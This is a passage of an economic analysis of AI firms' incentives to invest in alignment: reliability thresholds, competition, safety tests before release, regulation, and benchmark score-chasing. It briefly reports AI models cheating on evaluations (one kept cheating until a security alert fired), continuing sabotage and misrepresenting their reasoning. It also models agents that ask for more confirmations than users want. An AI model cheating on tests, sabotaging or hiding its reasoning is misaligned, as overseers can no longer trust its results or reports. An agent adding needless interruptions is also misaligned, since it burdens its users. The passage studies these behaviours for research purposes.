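But engineers may find it about as easy to halve a large number of errors as a small one. If so, a leader close to perfection loses this advantage, unless customers move on to longer jobs. The last column shows that halving the errors helps the agent at 0.95 more than the one at 0.999, which has little left to gain. The gain is largest for an agent that succeeds about a quarter of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the agent at 0.999 succeeds only 37% of the time, and halving its errors would raise that by 24 percentage points.

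The benchmark's rule can also give the wrong budget when returns are increasing. Suppose v(a) = 10a³, a can't exceed 1, and the firm is certain to win. The rule holds at a = 1/3, where the firm loses about $0.2 million. It would do better to invest nothing, and much better to choose a = 1, which earns it $5 million. Similarly, the laggard in the $1,000 example gains almost nothing from a small improvement but $360 a job from reaching 0.99. One large programme might therefore be profitable even if a series of cautious ones would look like a waste of money at every stage.

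The laggard may be able to catch up more cheaply by adding a monitor that finds and repairs nine in ten mistakes as they happen. This would raise reliability per step from 0.95 to 0.995 and the success rate from 0.6% to 61%. It could also sell its system for only part of the job. In a variant of the model where workers discard faulty items between stages, Kremer finds that the best workers take the last stages, because a mistake there ruins more finished work. Rembrandt, for example, had assistants prepare the canvas and painted the face and hands himself. Many apps on OpenRouter already use several models, so they could use a weaker system for the early steps.

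### Buyers who adopt in bundles

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) ask what happens when machines take over some of the tasks in such a job. The worker has a fixed amount of time and concentrates it on the remaining tasks, so automating one task changes the value of automating the others. Buyers may then adopt machines for several tasks at once, even if the machines improve smoothly in quality.

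In a hypothetical example, a worker divides a day among three tasks. The quality of each task equals the share of the day it gets, and the job's value is the product of the three qualities. Working alone, the worker achieves (1/3)³, or 3.7%, of the job's full value. If a machine with a quality of 0.9 takes over one task, the worker can spend half the day on each of the others, and the job reaches 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%. With two machines, the worker can spend the whole day on the remaining task, and the job reaches 0.9 × 0.9 × 1, or 81%. If each machine costs 30% of the job's full value, buying one is worse than buying none (−7.5% against 3.7%), but buying two leaves 21%.

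The buyer switches from no machines to two when machine quality reaches about 0.80, so a developer that raised quality from 0.50 to 0.79 would still sell this buyer nothing. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that productivity doesn't rise in proportion to AI quality when a firm lets AI carry out several consecutive steps on its own.

### A level below which nobody buys

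The cost of checking can also create a threshold. Suppose a person can do a job for $100, or pay $30 to check an agent's attempt and redo the job if the attempt is bad. If the agent is free and succeeds with probability p, using it costs 30 + 100(1 − p) on average, which is less than $100 only if p is above 30%. For a job with 100 steps, that requires a reliability of 0.988 per step. An agent with a reliability of 0.95 per step is therefore worthless to this customer, while one at 0.99 saves $6.60 a job and one at 0.999 saves about $60.

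Firms compete differently when customers require a minimum level of alignment. Suppose two firms each decide whether to spend $3 million to bring their system up to that level. A system is worth $10 million if it reaches the level and nothing otherwise. If only one firm reaches it, that firm collects the whole $10 million. If both do, their systems are equally good and price competition leaves them no revenue, as in the benchmark. The table gives profits in millions of dollars.

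| | B invests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | A loses 3, B loses 3 | A earns 7, B earns 0 |
| **A skips** | A earns 0, B earns 7 | A earns 0, B earns 0 |

If A invests and B skips, neither wants to change, because A would lose 7 by stopping and B would lose 3 by investing too. The same holds with the roles reversed, so there are two equilibria in which exactly one firm invests. The game doesn't determine which firm invests, though each would prefer to be the one that does.

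Firms that can't settle which of them will invest may randomise. A firm will randomise only if investing and skipping pay the same on average. When its rival invests with probability p, investing pays 10(1 − p) − 3 on average and skipping pays nothing, so p must be 0.7. Both firms then invest 49% of the time, exactly one invests 42% of the time, and neither invests 9% of the time.

Each firm's expected profit is zero in this third equilibrium. Total surplus averages $4.9 million, compared with $7 million when exactly one firm invests. Duplicated spending accounts for $1.47 million of the difference, and cases in which no firm reaches the threshold account for the other $0.63 million. Customers still prefer this equilibrium, because they get the whole $4.9 million and would get nothing from a single supplier that charged the full value.

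With more competitors, customers are more likely to have no usable system. If every firm randomises its investment in the same way, the chance that none invests is 9% with two firms, 16% with three and 22% with five, and it approaches 30% as the number grows. This happens because each firm becomes less likely to invest, and the extra firms don't fully offset that.

One firm can avoid this coordination problem by investing first and letting its rivals see that it has. The problem also disappears if price competition is milder. If each firm kept $4 million of revenue when both reached the threshold, investing would earn it at least $1 million whatever its rival did, so both would invest.

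### More caution than users want

An agent that asks permission before risky actions prevents accidents, but it also interrupts people. Suppose it plans 100 actions. Without a check, the riskiest would cause $20 of expected harm, the next $10, the third $6.67, and so on down to 20 cents. Asking about an action prevents its harm but costs the user $1 of time. The agent should ask about the 20 riskiest actions, which leaves the user $52 better off than if it never asked. Asking about all 100 makes the agent safest but shrinks the benefit to less than $4.

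An agent that interrupts its user 100 times isn't more aligned, since the user doesn't intend to be interrupted that often. But a firm that judges its agent only by the harm it avoids would keep adding interruptions and think it was making progress.

The firm can also change the number of confirmations at almost no cost. Treating c′(a) as zero, the benchmark's rule implies that the firm should choose the level where v′(a) is zero, whatever its chance of winning. A strong rival therefore gives the firm a reason to spend less on alignment research, but not to choose a worse setting. This assumes that the user bears both the harm and the interruptions. If the harm falls on other people, customers may prefer an agent that asks for too few confirmations.

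### Optimising an incomplete goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general reason for value to rise and then fall. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system a goal that mentions only some of them. The system maximizes this proxy goal. The attributes share limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another.

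Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

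Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement each begin at 1 and diversity and well-being each begin at 7, for a total value of 16. If the system shifts attention evenly, total value rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls to about 14, below where it started, as revenue and engagement approach 7.07 and the other two approach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.

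The loss in this example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large. As long as an attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum, the system can reduce it slightly to increase something the proxy counts. So if the system settles, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. For any level of value chosen beforehand, the outcome is worse than that level if at least one of those minimums is low enough.

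The proof assumes that the proxy never changes and that the system optimises it to the limit. It also assumes preferences and resources that make it impossible or undesirable to push the world too far in any direction. Under these assumptions, a system that pursues nine of the ten things its users care about may be worth far less than 90% as much as a fully aligned one. Finding the tenth also becomes more valuable as the system gets better at optimising, so a firm with a very capable model could have more reason to invest in alignment than a firm with a weak one.

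Relaxing the assumptions changes the result. If the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in the proxy is a real gain, though it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly to cover whatever matters most at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small steps then make things better, provided the system doesn't waste resources. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

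*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy can fail badly without leaving anything out. In its example, a system can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final one, which gives a large reward, M, followed by a long stretch without another. The true reward for the intermediate goal is small. If the proxy sets it at M/20, the system gets more by staying and collecting M/20 at every step than by collecting M once and then waiting. It never goes on to the final goal, even though the proxy is correct everywhere else.

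Commercial developers do revise their proxies, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The theorem applies less well to faults like that one than to faults that developers notice too late or can't reverse.

### What measured task lengths show

The best data on the curve's shape come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, then fits a curve for each system that predicts its success rate from task length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% horizon as the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct the scores, so the results reflect some alignment as well as competence.

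According to METR figures cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. A customer who needs it to succeed 80% of the time, rather than 50%, could therefore give it tasks less than a fifth as long.

A note by METR (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

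Here h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two GPT-5 figures imply a β of about 0.81. The table compares the resulting curve with the O-ring prediction for an agent that has the same 50% horizon and makes independent errors at a constant rate.

| Task length | METR's curve for GPT-5 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
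| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% | 25% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 24% | 6% |

GPT-5 did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the O-ring model predicts, so its success rate fell more gradually with task length. This is probably because its errors weren't independent. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that always fails a task probably lacks a particular skill, and making slightly fewer errors at every step wouldn't help it much.

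The customers with the most to lose from a mistake care about very high reliability, where data are lacking. The formula would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be very sensitive to faulty tasks.

Even the horizons METR does report are rough. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, after publishing the GPT-5 figures. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times shifts the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely changes how fast they double.

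Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily again. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer could see its system's horizon jump after a modest improvement, then stall even though the system kept improving at the same rate.

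Tests on real work give more support to the idea of a threshold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. An employer that needed that standard would have used none of them, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful. But on such design tasks the best models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

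AI systems can perform much worse in ordinary work than tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real jobs often lack. None of these measurements separates alignment from competence or records what customers would pay, so they can't show how the value of alignment alone rises.

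Even if each customer requires a minimum level of alignment, the market as a whole may have no threshold. If those minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each improvement in alignment wins over a few more customers, and total value rises in proportion to alignment, as the benchmark assumes. A jump in value is more likely where many buyers share one standard, for example because the same regulator or insurer sets it.

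## How do imperfect safety tests change the decision to release?

A firm that finishes its alignment work rarely knows whether the work succeeded. It can release the system at once, or test it first and risk losing customers to a rival. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice over two periods. A safe system earns its maker a profit of 1 in each period it has the whole market. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe as soon as it is released, and the firm must pay L. The firm can then withdraw the system, which ends the damage.

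A firm that does not release its system in the first period can test it, then decide whether to release it in the second. Testing harms nobody but is less reliable than release, which reveals for certain whether the system is safe.

### What a pass tells the firm

Let λ be the chance, before any test, that the system is unsafe. The test catches an unsafe system with probability β and never condemns a safe one, so a fail is conclusive but a pass isn't. Safe systems make up 1 − λ of all cases and always pass. Unsafe systems that slip through make up another λ(1 − β). After a pass, the chance that the system is unsafe is therefore

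λ(1 − β)/(1 − βλ)

Suppose λ is 0.2 and β is 0.8. Of 100 such systems, 80 are safe and pass, and 4 of the 20 unsafe ones pass too. A system that passes has a 4 in 84, or 4.8%, chance of being unsafe.

A pass multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 1 − β, which here lowers them from 1:4 to 1:20. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses odds to work out how much testing a cautious regulator needs. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the tests must cut the odds to 1:100. In the model by Choi and colleagues, that would take a β of 0.99. The regulator needs 915 clean results if an unsafe model causes harm at a rate of 1 in 100, which is within reach of existing practice, but about 92,000 if the rate is 1 in 10,000, which is out of reach.

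### When a single firm should test first

Without a rival, the firm compares two payoffs, where δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first:

- releasing at once: (1 + δ)(1 − λ) − λL
- testing first: δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

With L = 6 and δ = 1, the firm earns 0.40 if it releases at once and 0.56 if it tests first. By testing, it gives up a period of profit but avoids four fifths of the expected damages. The table gives the highest risk at which each statement holds.

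| | Highest λ | With β = 0.8, L = 6, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release pays within a single period | 1/(1 + L) | 14.3% |
| Releasing at once beats testing first | 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L) | 17.2% |
| Releasing at once is profitable | (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + L) | 25.0% |
| Testing first is profitable | 1/(1 + (1 − β)L) | 45.5% |

This firm releases the system at once if the risk is below 17.2%, tests first if it is between 17.2% and 45.5%, and abandons the system if it is higher. Between 14.3% and 17.2%, the firm releases even though it expects to lose money in the first period, because it learns from the release whether to continue.

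A poor test doesn't affect the decision at all. Suppose the two periods count equally and the test catches exactly half of unsafe systems. A firm that tests first then gets half the profit it would get from releasing at once and pays half the damages, so its payoff is exactly half as large. If releasing at once is profitable, it is the better choice, and if it loses money, so does testing first. A weaker test makes waiting even less attractive. For other values of δ, the cutoff is

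β* = δ/(1 + δ)

A firm that cares more about the second period needs a better test before it will wait, because releasing immediately also gives it perfect information for that period.

### How much of the harm the firm should pay for

Users gain from a safe system too. Let C be their benefit per period and D the total harm from an unsafe system, including whatever the firm pays for. Society's payoffs have the same form as the firm's, with 1 + C in place of the profit of 1 and D in place of L. The firm therefore chooses as society would if

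L = D/(1 + C)

If C is 2 and D is 18, the right liability is 6, a third of the harm. A firm liable for all 18 would be too cautious, because it would bear the whole harm but collect only a third of the benefit. At a risk of 30%, for instance, it would abandon a system that society would want it to test and release if it passed.

The rule also depends on the firm being able to pay. If bankruptcy limited its payment to 1 in the running example, releasing at once would earn it 1.40 and testing first only 0.76, so it would skip the test. If a catastrophe cost many times what the firm is worth, no court could collect the liability given by the formula.

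### A rival that may release first

Choi and colleagues then add an identical second firm. If both firms are on the market, they split the profits and any damages in proportion to their market shares. The shares are equal if the firms entered at the same time. If one entered a period earlier and its system proved safe, it has a first-mover advantage and keeps a market share k of more than half.

Suppose k is 0.75 and the two systems' risks are independent, with the other numbers as before. The table gives each firm's payoff.

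| | B releases early | B tests first |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases early** | A earns 0.280, B earns 0.280 | A earns 0.232, B earns 0.224 |
| **A tests first** | A earns 0.224, B earns 0.232 | A earns 0.325, B earns 0.325 |

If both release early, each expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, half of what a single firm would lose. In the second period, a firm with a safe system gets half the market if its rival's system is also safe and all of it otherwise. This is worth 0.48 on average, for a total of 0.28.

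For a firm that tests first while its rival releases, the whole market would be worth 0.56. The firm gets the whole market if the rival has had to withdraw (20% of the time) and a quarter of it otherwise, so its average share is 40% and it earns 0.224. If both test first, each firm's rival passes 84% of the time, so a firm's average share is 58% and it earns 0.325. A firm that releases alone loses 0.4 in the first period. It earns an average of 0.632 in the second, because it keeps at least three quarters of the market if its system is safe, for a total of 0.232.

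Each firm's best response is to do what its rival does, so both releasing early and both testing first are equilibria. Each firm earns 16% more when both test first. Choi and colleagues call the early-release equilibrium a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

This trap is easier to escape than the one in the opening payoff table, where each firm gained by breaking an agreement to invest. Here, a firm that expects its rival to test has no reason to release early, so a credible announcement by one firm that it will test might be enough to persuade the other to test too. But if the first mover keeps more than about 89% of the market, releasing early is more profitable whatever the rival does. The trap disappears if the first mover keeps less than 62.5%, because testing first is then the best response even to a rival that releases early.

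Much therefore depends on how large the first-mover advantage is in practice. Choi and colleagues list several sources of it, including data from early users, better internal models that speed up the next round of research, and agents that become hard to replace once they learn a user's habits. But they also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that data gives a weaker advantage when rivals can get the same data or when learning soon levels off.

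*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the leading developer's median frontier release comes one week after a rival's. This could mean that firms can't risk being late, or that a firm can be a week late and still lead. The paper also models releases as a game in which firms try to pre-empt each other. In that game, the lead changes eight to twelve times a year when a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of the leading developers' combined annual revenue. If customers switch to the new leader each time, a first mover won't keep its extra market share for long, so firms lose less by delaying a release to test.

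### Letting the rival take the risk

Many AI systems share methods and base models, so a fault in one may well be in another. Choi and colleagues measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the risks are independent and 1 if the systems are always both safe or both unsafe. When the risks are correlated, a firm can learn about its own system by watching what happens to its rival's.

Suppose a firm's system passes its safety test, but the rival's system has just caused a catastrophe. The firm still releases its system if the test is good and the correlation between the two systems' safety is low. If the test is poor or the correlation is high, the firm gives more weight to the rival's failure and doesn't release. Under those conditions, it also has a reason to let the rival release first.

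A variant of the example shows how strong that reason can be. Let ρ be 1, λ 0.22 and β 0.75, with L, δ and k unchanged. Each firm earns 0.120 if both release early and 0.101 if both test first. If only one releases early, it earns 0.045, while the firm that waits earns 0.195 without any risk, since it enters only if its rival's system turns out to be safe. Both firms therefore wait, although both would earn more if they released early together. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

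Entry is "insufficient" here in the sense that more of it would raise the firms' combined profit. If liability follows the formula, more entry would also be better for society. But if C is 2, early release is better for society in this variant only if the harm is below 18.9, barely above the 18 that corresponds to a liability of 6. For catastrophes much larger than the firms' liability, free-riding could protect the public.

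Correlation between the two systems' safety can also encourage early release. It raises the chance that both systems are safe, and the first mover has a rival to keep out only if both are. If the test is informative enough that firms ignore each other's results, this is the effect that matters, so similar technologies make a race more likely.

### Three regimes, and why a better test may not help

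Choi and colleagues set both L and δ to 1 and compare what competing firms do with what would maximise their combined profit. When the risk is below 50%, firms release at once whether they compete or cooperate. This limit is high because the liability, L, is low. With L = 6, it falls to 14.3%.

Above 50%, there are three regimes. If k is 0.75, they are:

- **Race to the bottom**, at risks of 50% to 60%. Both firms may release early even though they would earn more if both waited.
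- **Insufficient entry**, at risks of 60% to about 73%. One or both may wait even though they would earn more if both released.
- **No distortion**, above about 73%. Early release is so risky that nobody would choose it, with or without competition.

A regime's label means that the distortion occurs for only some combinations of test quality and correlation. A larger first-mover advantage extends the race to the bottom to higher risks, though never beyond 67%. The classification also assumes that when there are two equilibria, firms reach the one that is better for both. Without that assumption, races are much more common and can occur even when the risks are independent.

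Improving the test can first create a distortion and then remove it. The next table uses the earlier example with independent risks and changes only the test.

| Unsafe systems caught | Each firm's profit if both release early | If both test first | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.18 | Both release early |
| 70% | 0.28 | 0.25 | Either |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.32 | Either |
| 95% | 0.28 | 0.44 | Both test first |

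At 60%, the test is too weak to be worth waiting for, so the firms lose nothing by releasing early. If the test catches between about 74% and 92%, both firms would earn more if both waited, but each still releases if it expects the other to. Firms that release early in this range are no worse off than they were with a poor test, but they miss a gain that the better test made possible. Above about 92%, each firm earns more by waiting even if its rival releases.

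Even a perfect test doesn't guarantee that firms will wait. In this example, the trap remains with a perfect test if the first mover keeps more than 81% of the market. Choi and colleagues also find a small range of cases, with a large first-mover advantage and risks only slightly above 50%, in which firms always release early. In those cases, better tests only increase what firms lose by not waiting.

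Their model takes the quality of the system and the test as given, but the example can show what firms would gain by improving either. If both firms release early, a better test is worth nothing to them, because neither uses it. If both test first, raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% increases each firm's profit by more than a third. By contrast, each percentage point that a firm adds to its system's chance of being safe is worth 0.041 to it if both release early but only 0.013 if both test first, because the test would have caught most of the failures anyway. Testing therefore partly replaces alignment investment, and a firm that releases early has more reason to make its system safe beforehand than one that tests first.

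The firms in this model share the market without cutting prices, whereas in the benchmark model two firms with equally good systems earn nothing. When Choi and colleagues let competition reduce profits slightly, the range in which firms race to the bottom grew in the case they examined.

### A regulator that can require a test

If the firms are stuck in the early equilibrium with a test that catches 80%, a rule requiring both to test first raises each firm's profit from 0.28 to 0.325, so they might support it. With a test that catches only 60%, the same rule would lower each firm's profit to 0.18. Society would also lose if liability equaled the true harm, but it would gain if the true harm were at least 30% higher than the harm used to set liability.

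*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies such a regulator in a model with a single developer. The test is a trial on a limited number of users, which may harm other people while it lasts. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. The results become public, and the developer or the regulator then decides whether the system is released to everyone.

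An unregulated developer makes the trial too large and releases too readily, because it ignores most of the harm to others. Liability would correct this if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risks, but developers may be more optimistic. Suppose a system earns $6 per user, and the regulator expects it to cause $10 of harm per user while the developer expects $2. A developer that has to pay for all the harm still expects to make $4 per user, so it releases a system that the regulator expects to cost society a net $4 per user.

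The regulator could instead tax developers in advance for the harm it expects. But to get the right size of trial, it would have to adjust the tax for each developer's beliefs. It can't observe those beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Under a single tax rate, the most optimistic developers would run trials that are too large, and the least optimistic would run trials that are too small.

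Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator can achieve the best outcome without knowing developers' beliefs by capping the size of the trial, then approving or withdrawing the system. The right size depends on the value of what the trial may reveal, divided by the net cost of serving one more trial user. In an invented example, 1 million people could use the system, a trial on 100,000 is sure to be informative, and the chance of learning rises with the square root of the trial's size. If the ratio is 0.1, the trial should have 25,000 users, which gives it a 50% chance of being informative. A developer who thinks the ratio is 0.2 would want all 100,000. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the regulator does, so they all run the largest trial the cap allows.

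An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023), found instead that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. The policy in the 2026 version combines testing with approval. It also works when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause, a case in which liability fails even if everyone agrees about the risks.

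Approval depends on the regulator seeing the test results. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm's results are private. A firm that learned of a fault would have a reason to keep quiet if it expected to pay for only part of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues also leave out rivals, so the developer in their model loses no customers to competitors during the trial.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as a voluntary example of the trials they model. More than 50 financial regulators already let firms try out products on a limited number of customers. The European Union's AI Act provides for similar trials and bans some uses, while the United States relies more on liability after harm occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues think the American approach suits cases where developers know much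 more than regulators and the two broadly agree about the risks.

### False alarms

Choi and colleagues assume that a safe system always passes. If the test wrongly fails a share f of safe systems, the belief after a pass becomes

λ(1 − β)/[λ(1 − β) + (1 − λ)(1 − f)]

With λ = 0.2, β = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a system that passes has a 5.3% chance of being unsafe, up from 4.8% when f = 0. The change is larger for a system that fails, which now has a one in three chance of being safe. A firm with a liability of 6 would still hold the failed system back, but one with a liability below 0.5 would release it.

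False alarms also make waiting less profitable. In the two-firm example, a 10% false alarm rate lowers each firm's profit when both test first from 0.325 to 0.298. Above about 15%, both firms would earn more if both released early. Above 20%, testing first is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by releasing early even if its rival waits. Making a test stricter usually raises both β and f, so it could lead firms to skip the test.

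### Releases that can't be undone

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Suppose an unsafe system goes on causing the same harm in the second period. A single firm then releases at once only if λ is below

1/(1 + L + δβL)

which is 8.5% in the example instead of 17.2%. The cutoff β* also disappears. Early release no longer gives the firm information it can act on, so even a weak test is worth waiting for at some levels of risk.

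The trap also disappears, provided the firms pay for the continuing harm. If both release early, each now loses 0.4 instead of earning 0.28, so a firm can always do better by staying out. But if the first catastrophe has already bankrupted the firm, further damages don't deter it, and the gap between its interests and the public's grows.

In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a trial is useless when release is irreversible, because nobody can act on what it reveals. The regulator should then allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. Choi and colleagues reach a different result because the test in their model takes place before any release, whereas a trial on real users is itself a small release.

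Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom Guerreiro and colleagues quote, has argued that the only way to address AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn". That makes sense if the firm can withdraw the system after limited damage. One remedy that Choi and colleagues suggest is public support for open-weight models. These free alternatives would reduce the first-mover advantage and so the pressure to release early, but a developer could not withdraw an unsafe one from circulation.

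## What do firms invest in when customers see only a noisy score?

Choi and colleagues assume that each firm's test results stay private. In practice, developers publish many of them, and customers who can't judge alignment for themselves may use the scores to choose a system. If they do, a firm that improves its system earns more only if its score rises and customers trust the score.

### Why noise lowers the return

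Bengt Holmström worked out the logic for managers in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which first appeared in 1982. Employers see managers' results but not their talent or effort. Managers work hard to seem talented, but employers attribute part of any good result to luck, so extra effort raises a manager's future pay by less than it raises the result.

For an AI developer, let τ be the spread (standard deviation) of true quality among systems that received the same alignment investment, and let σ be the spread of the test noise. (In the benchmark model, σ measured luck instead.) Customers see the score but not the investment. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, a score one point higher than customers expected should raise their estimate of quality by

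τ²/(τ² + σ²)

points. A firm that quietly makes its system one point better raises its score by one point on average, but customers pay for only this fraction of the improvement. With τ at 1, the fraction is 1 for a perfect test, 1/2 when σ is 1 and 1/5 when σ is 2.

In the benchmark model with a luck parameter of 10, two equal firms each invest 0.5. If customers see only a score whose noise is as large as the spread in quality, each firm's return halves and it invests 0.25. Total surplus falls from $6.49 million to $4.70 million. About $1.2 million of the loss comes from customers picking the worse system more often, and the other $0.6 million comes from both firms investing less.

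The chance of losing to a rival reduces both a firm's return on alignment and alignment's expected value to society. Noise in the score reduces only the firm's return, because alignment in a system that customers use is worth its full value to society whatever the test showed. Noise therefore makes firms invest less than is best for society, even though customers know how much a firm has reason to invest and, on average, pay the right price for its alignment.

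Averaging four tests with independent errors halves the noise, so a σ of 2 becomes 1 and the multiplier rises from 1/5 to 1/2. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the tests share. If that error has a spread of 1, the same as true quality, no number of tests will lift the multiplier above 1/2.

The multiplier is also low when customers think all the leading systems are about equally aligned, because they will attribute an unusual score to chance. With τ at 0.5 and σ at 1, the multiplier is 1/5. Holmström's managers face a similar situation late in their careers, when one more result hardly changes anyone's opinion of them. With τ and σ both at 1, the first score gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the third 1/4. The same applies to a developer with a long record if its strengths carry over from model to model, but a new training method would make the old record less relevant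 and restore some of the incentive.

Real systems seem to differ, even when they come from the same developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and that its outputs were more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do either. AISI cautions that it tested only a limited number of scenarios.

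### Paying for the score instead

Firms can raise a system's score without making it more aligned, for example through training that improves its behaviour only in situations resembling the test. Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), where workers have several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test results may neglect whatever the test leaves out, so strong rewards for the measured task can be worse than a fixed wage.

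Score-chasing crowds out alignment when the two compete for the same resources. If the same engineers do both, time spent on one leaves less time for the other. If a firm has separate staff for each, score-chasing wastes money but doesn't change alignment investment.

To show the second case in the two-firm example, let g be spending on score-chasing and the total cost be 5a² + 5g² + 5ag, where the last term represents competition for engineers. Alignment adds 10a to both the score and the system's true value. Score-chasing adds 10k·g to the score alone, so k measures how effective it is compared with alignment. The noise is again as large as the spread in quality, so each firm gains 2.5 from a unit of alignment and 2.5k from a unit of score-chasing.

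| k | Alignment investment | Score-chasing | Added to the score | Added to true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0 |

A weak form of score-chasing does no harm because firms don't use it. As it becomes more effective, the score quadruples while alignment investment falls to zero. Customers who understand this will subtract the expected inflation from every score. They would deduct the same amount from the honest score of a firm that refused to chase scores, so every firm keeps doing it. In the last row, each firm spends $1.25 million, four times as much as in the first, and none of it improves alignment.

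A less noisy test makes the outcome in the last row worse. If the variance of the noise halved, the multiplier would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, and each firm would raise its score-chasing from 0.50 to 0.67 and still invest nothing in alignment. A regulator or customer who wants better incentives therefore has to make score-chasing less effective rather than make the score more precise.

Sometimes the model itself tries to raise its score by cheating. AISI counts attempts to cheat in its capability tests and treats the counts as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some. In one cybersecurity test, a mistake by AISI made the task impossible, and the model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

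Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has a section on the danger of "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people aim at it. The decline in measured misalignment during 2025, which Rinehart credits to competition, could in principle have come from better systems, score-chasing or both.

### Why the top scorer disappoints

Even if no firm chases scores, the system with the best score is usually worse than its score suggests. Suppose five firms invest equally, so their systems differ only by luck, and set the average quality at zero. If τ and σ are both 1, the highest of the five scores averages about 1.64, but the true quality of the system that earned it averages about 0.82. That system was probably both better than average and lucky in its test, and luck in the test doesn't benefit customers. If customers could identify the truly best system, they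 would get an average quality of about 1.16.

The gap between the top score and the quality of the system that earned it widens with more competitors or a noisier test. With ten firms and a σ of 1, the top score averages 2.18 and the system's quality averages 1.09. With five firms and a σ of 2, the top score averages 2.60 and the quality 0.52. With two firms, the one with the higher score has the better system 75% of the time if σ is 1, and 65% if σ is 2.

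Companies bidding for oil fields have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The company that most overestimates the oil tends to win. A customer who multiplies the top score by τ²/(τ² + σ²) won't be disappointed on average, however many rivals the system beat. If τ and σ are equal, a customer who doesn't adjust the score will expect twice what the system delivers on average.

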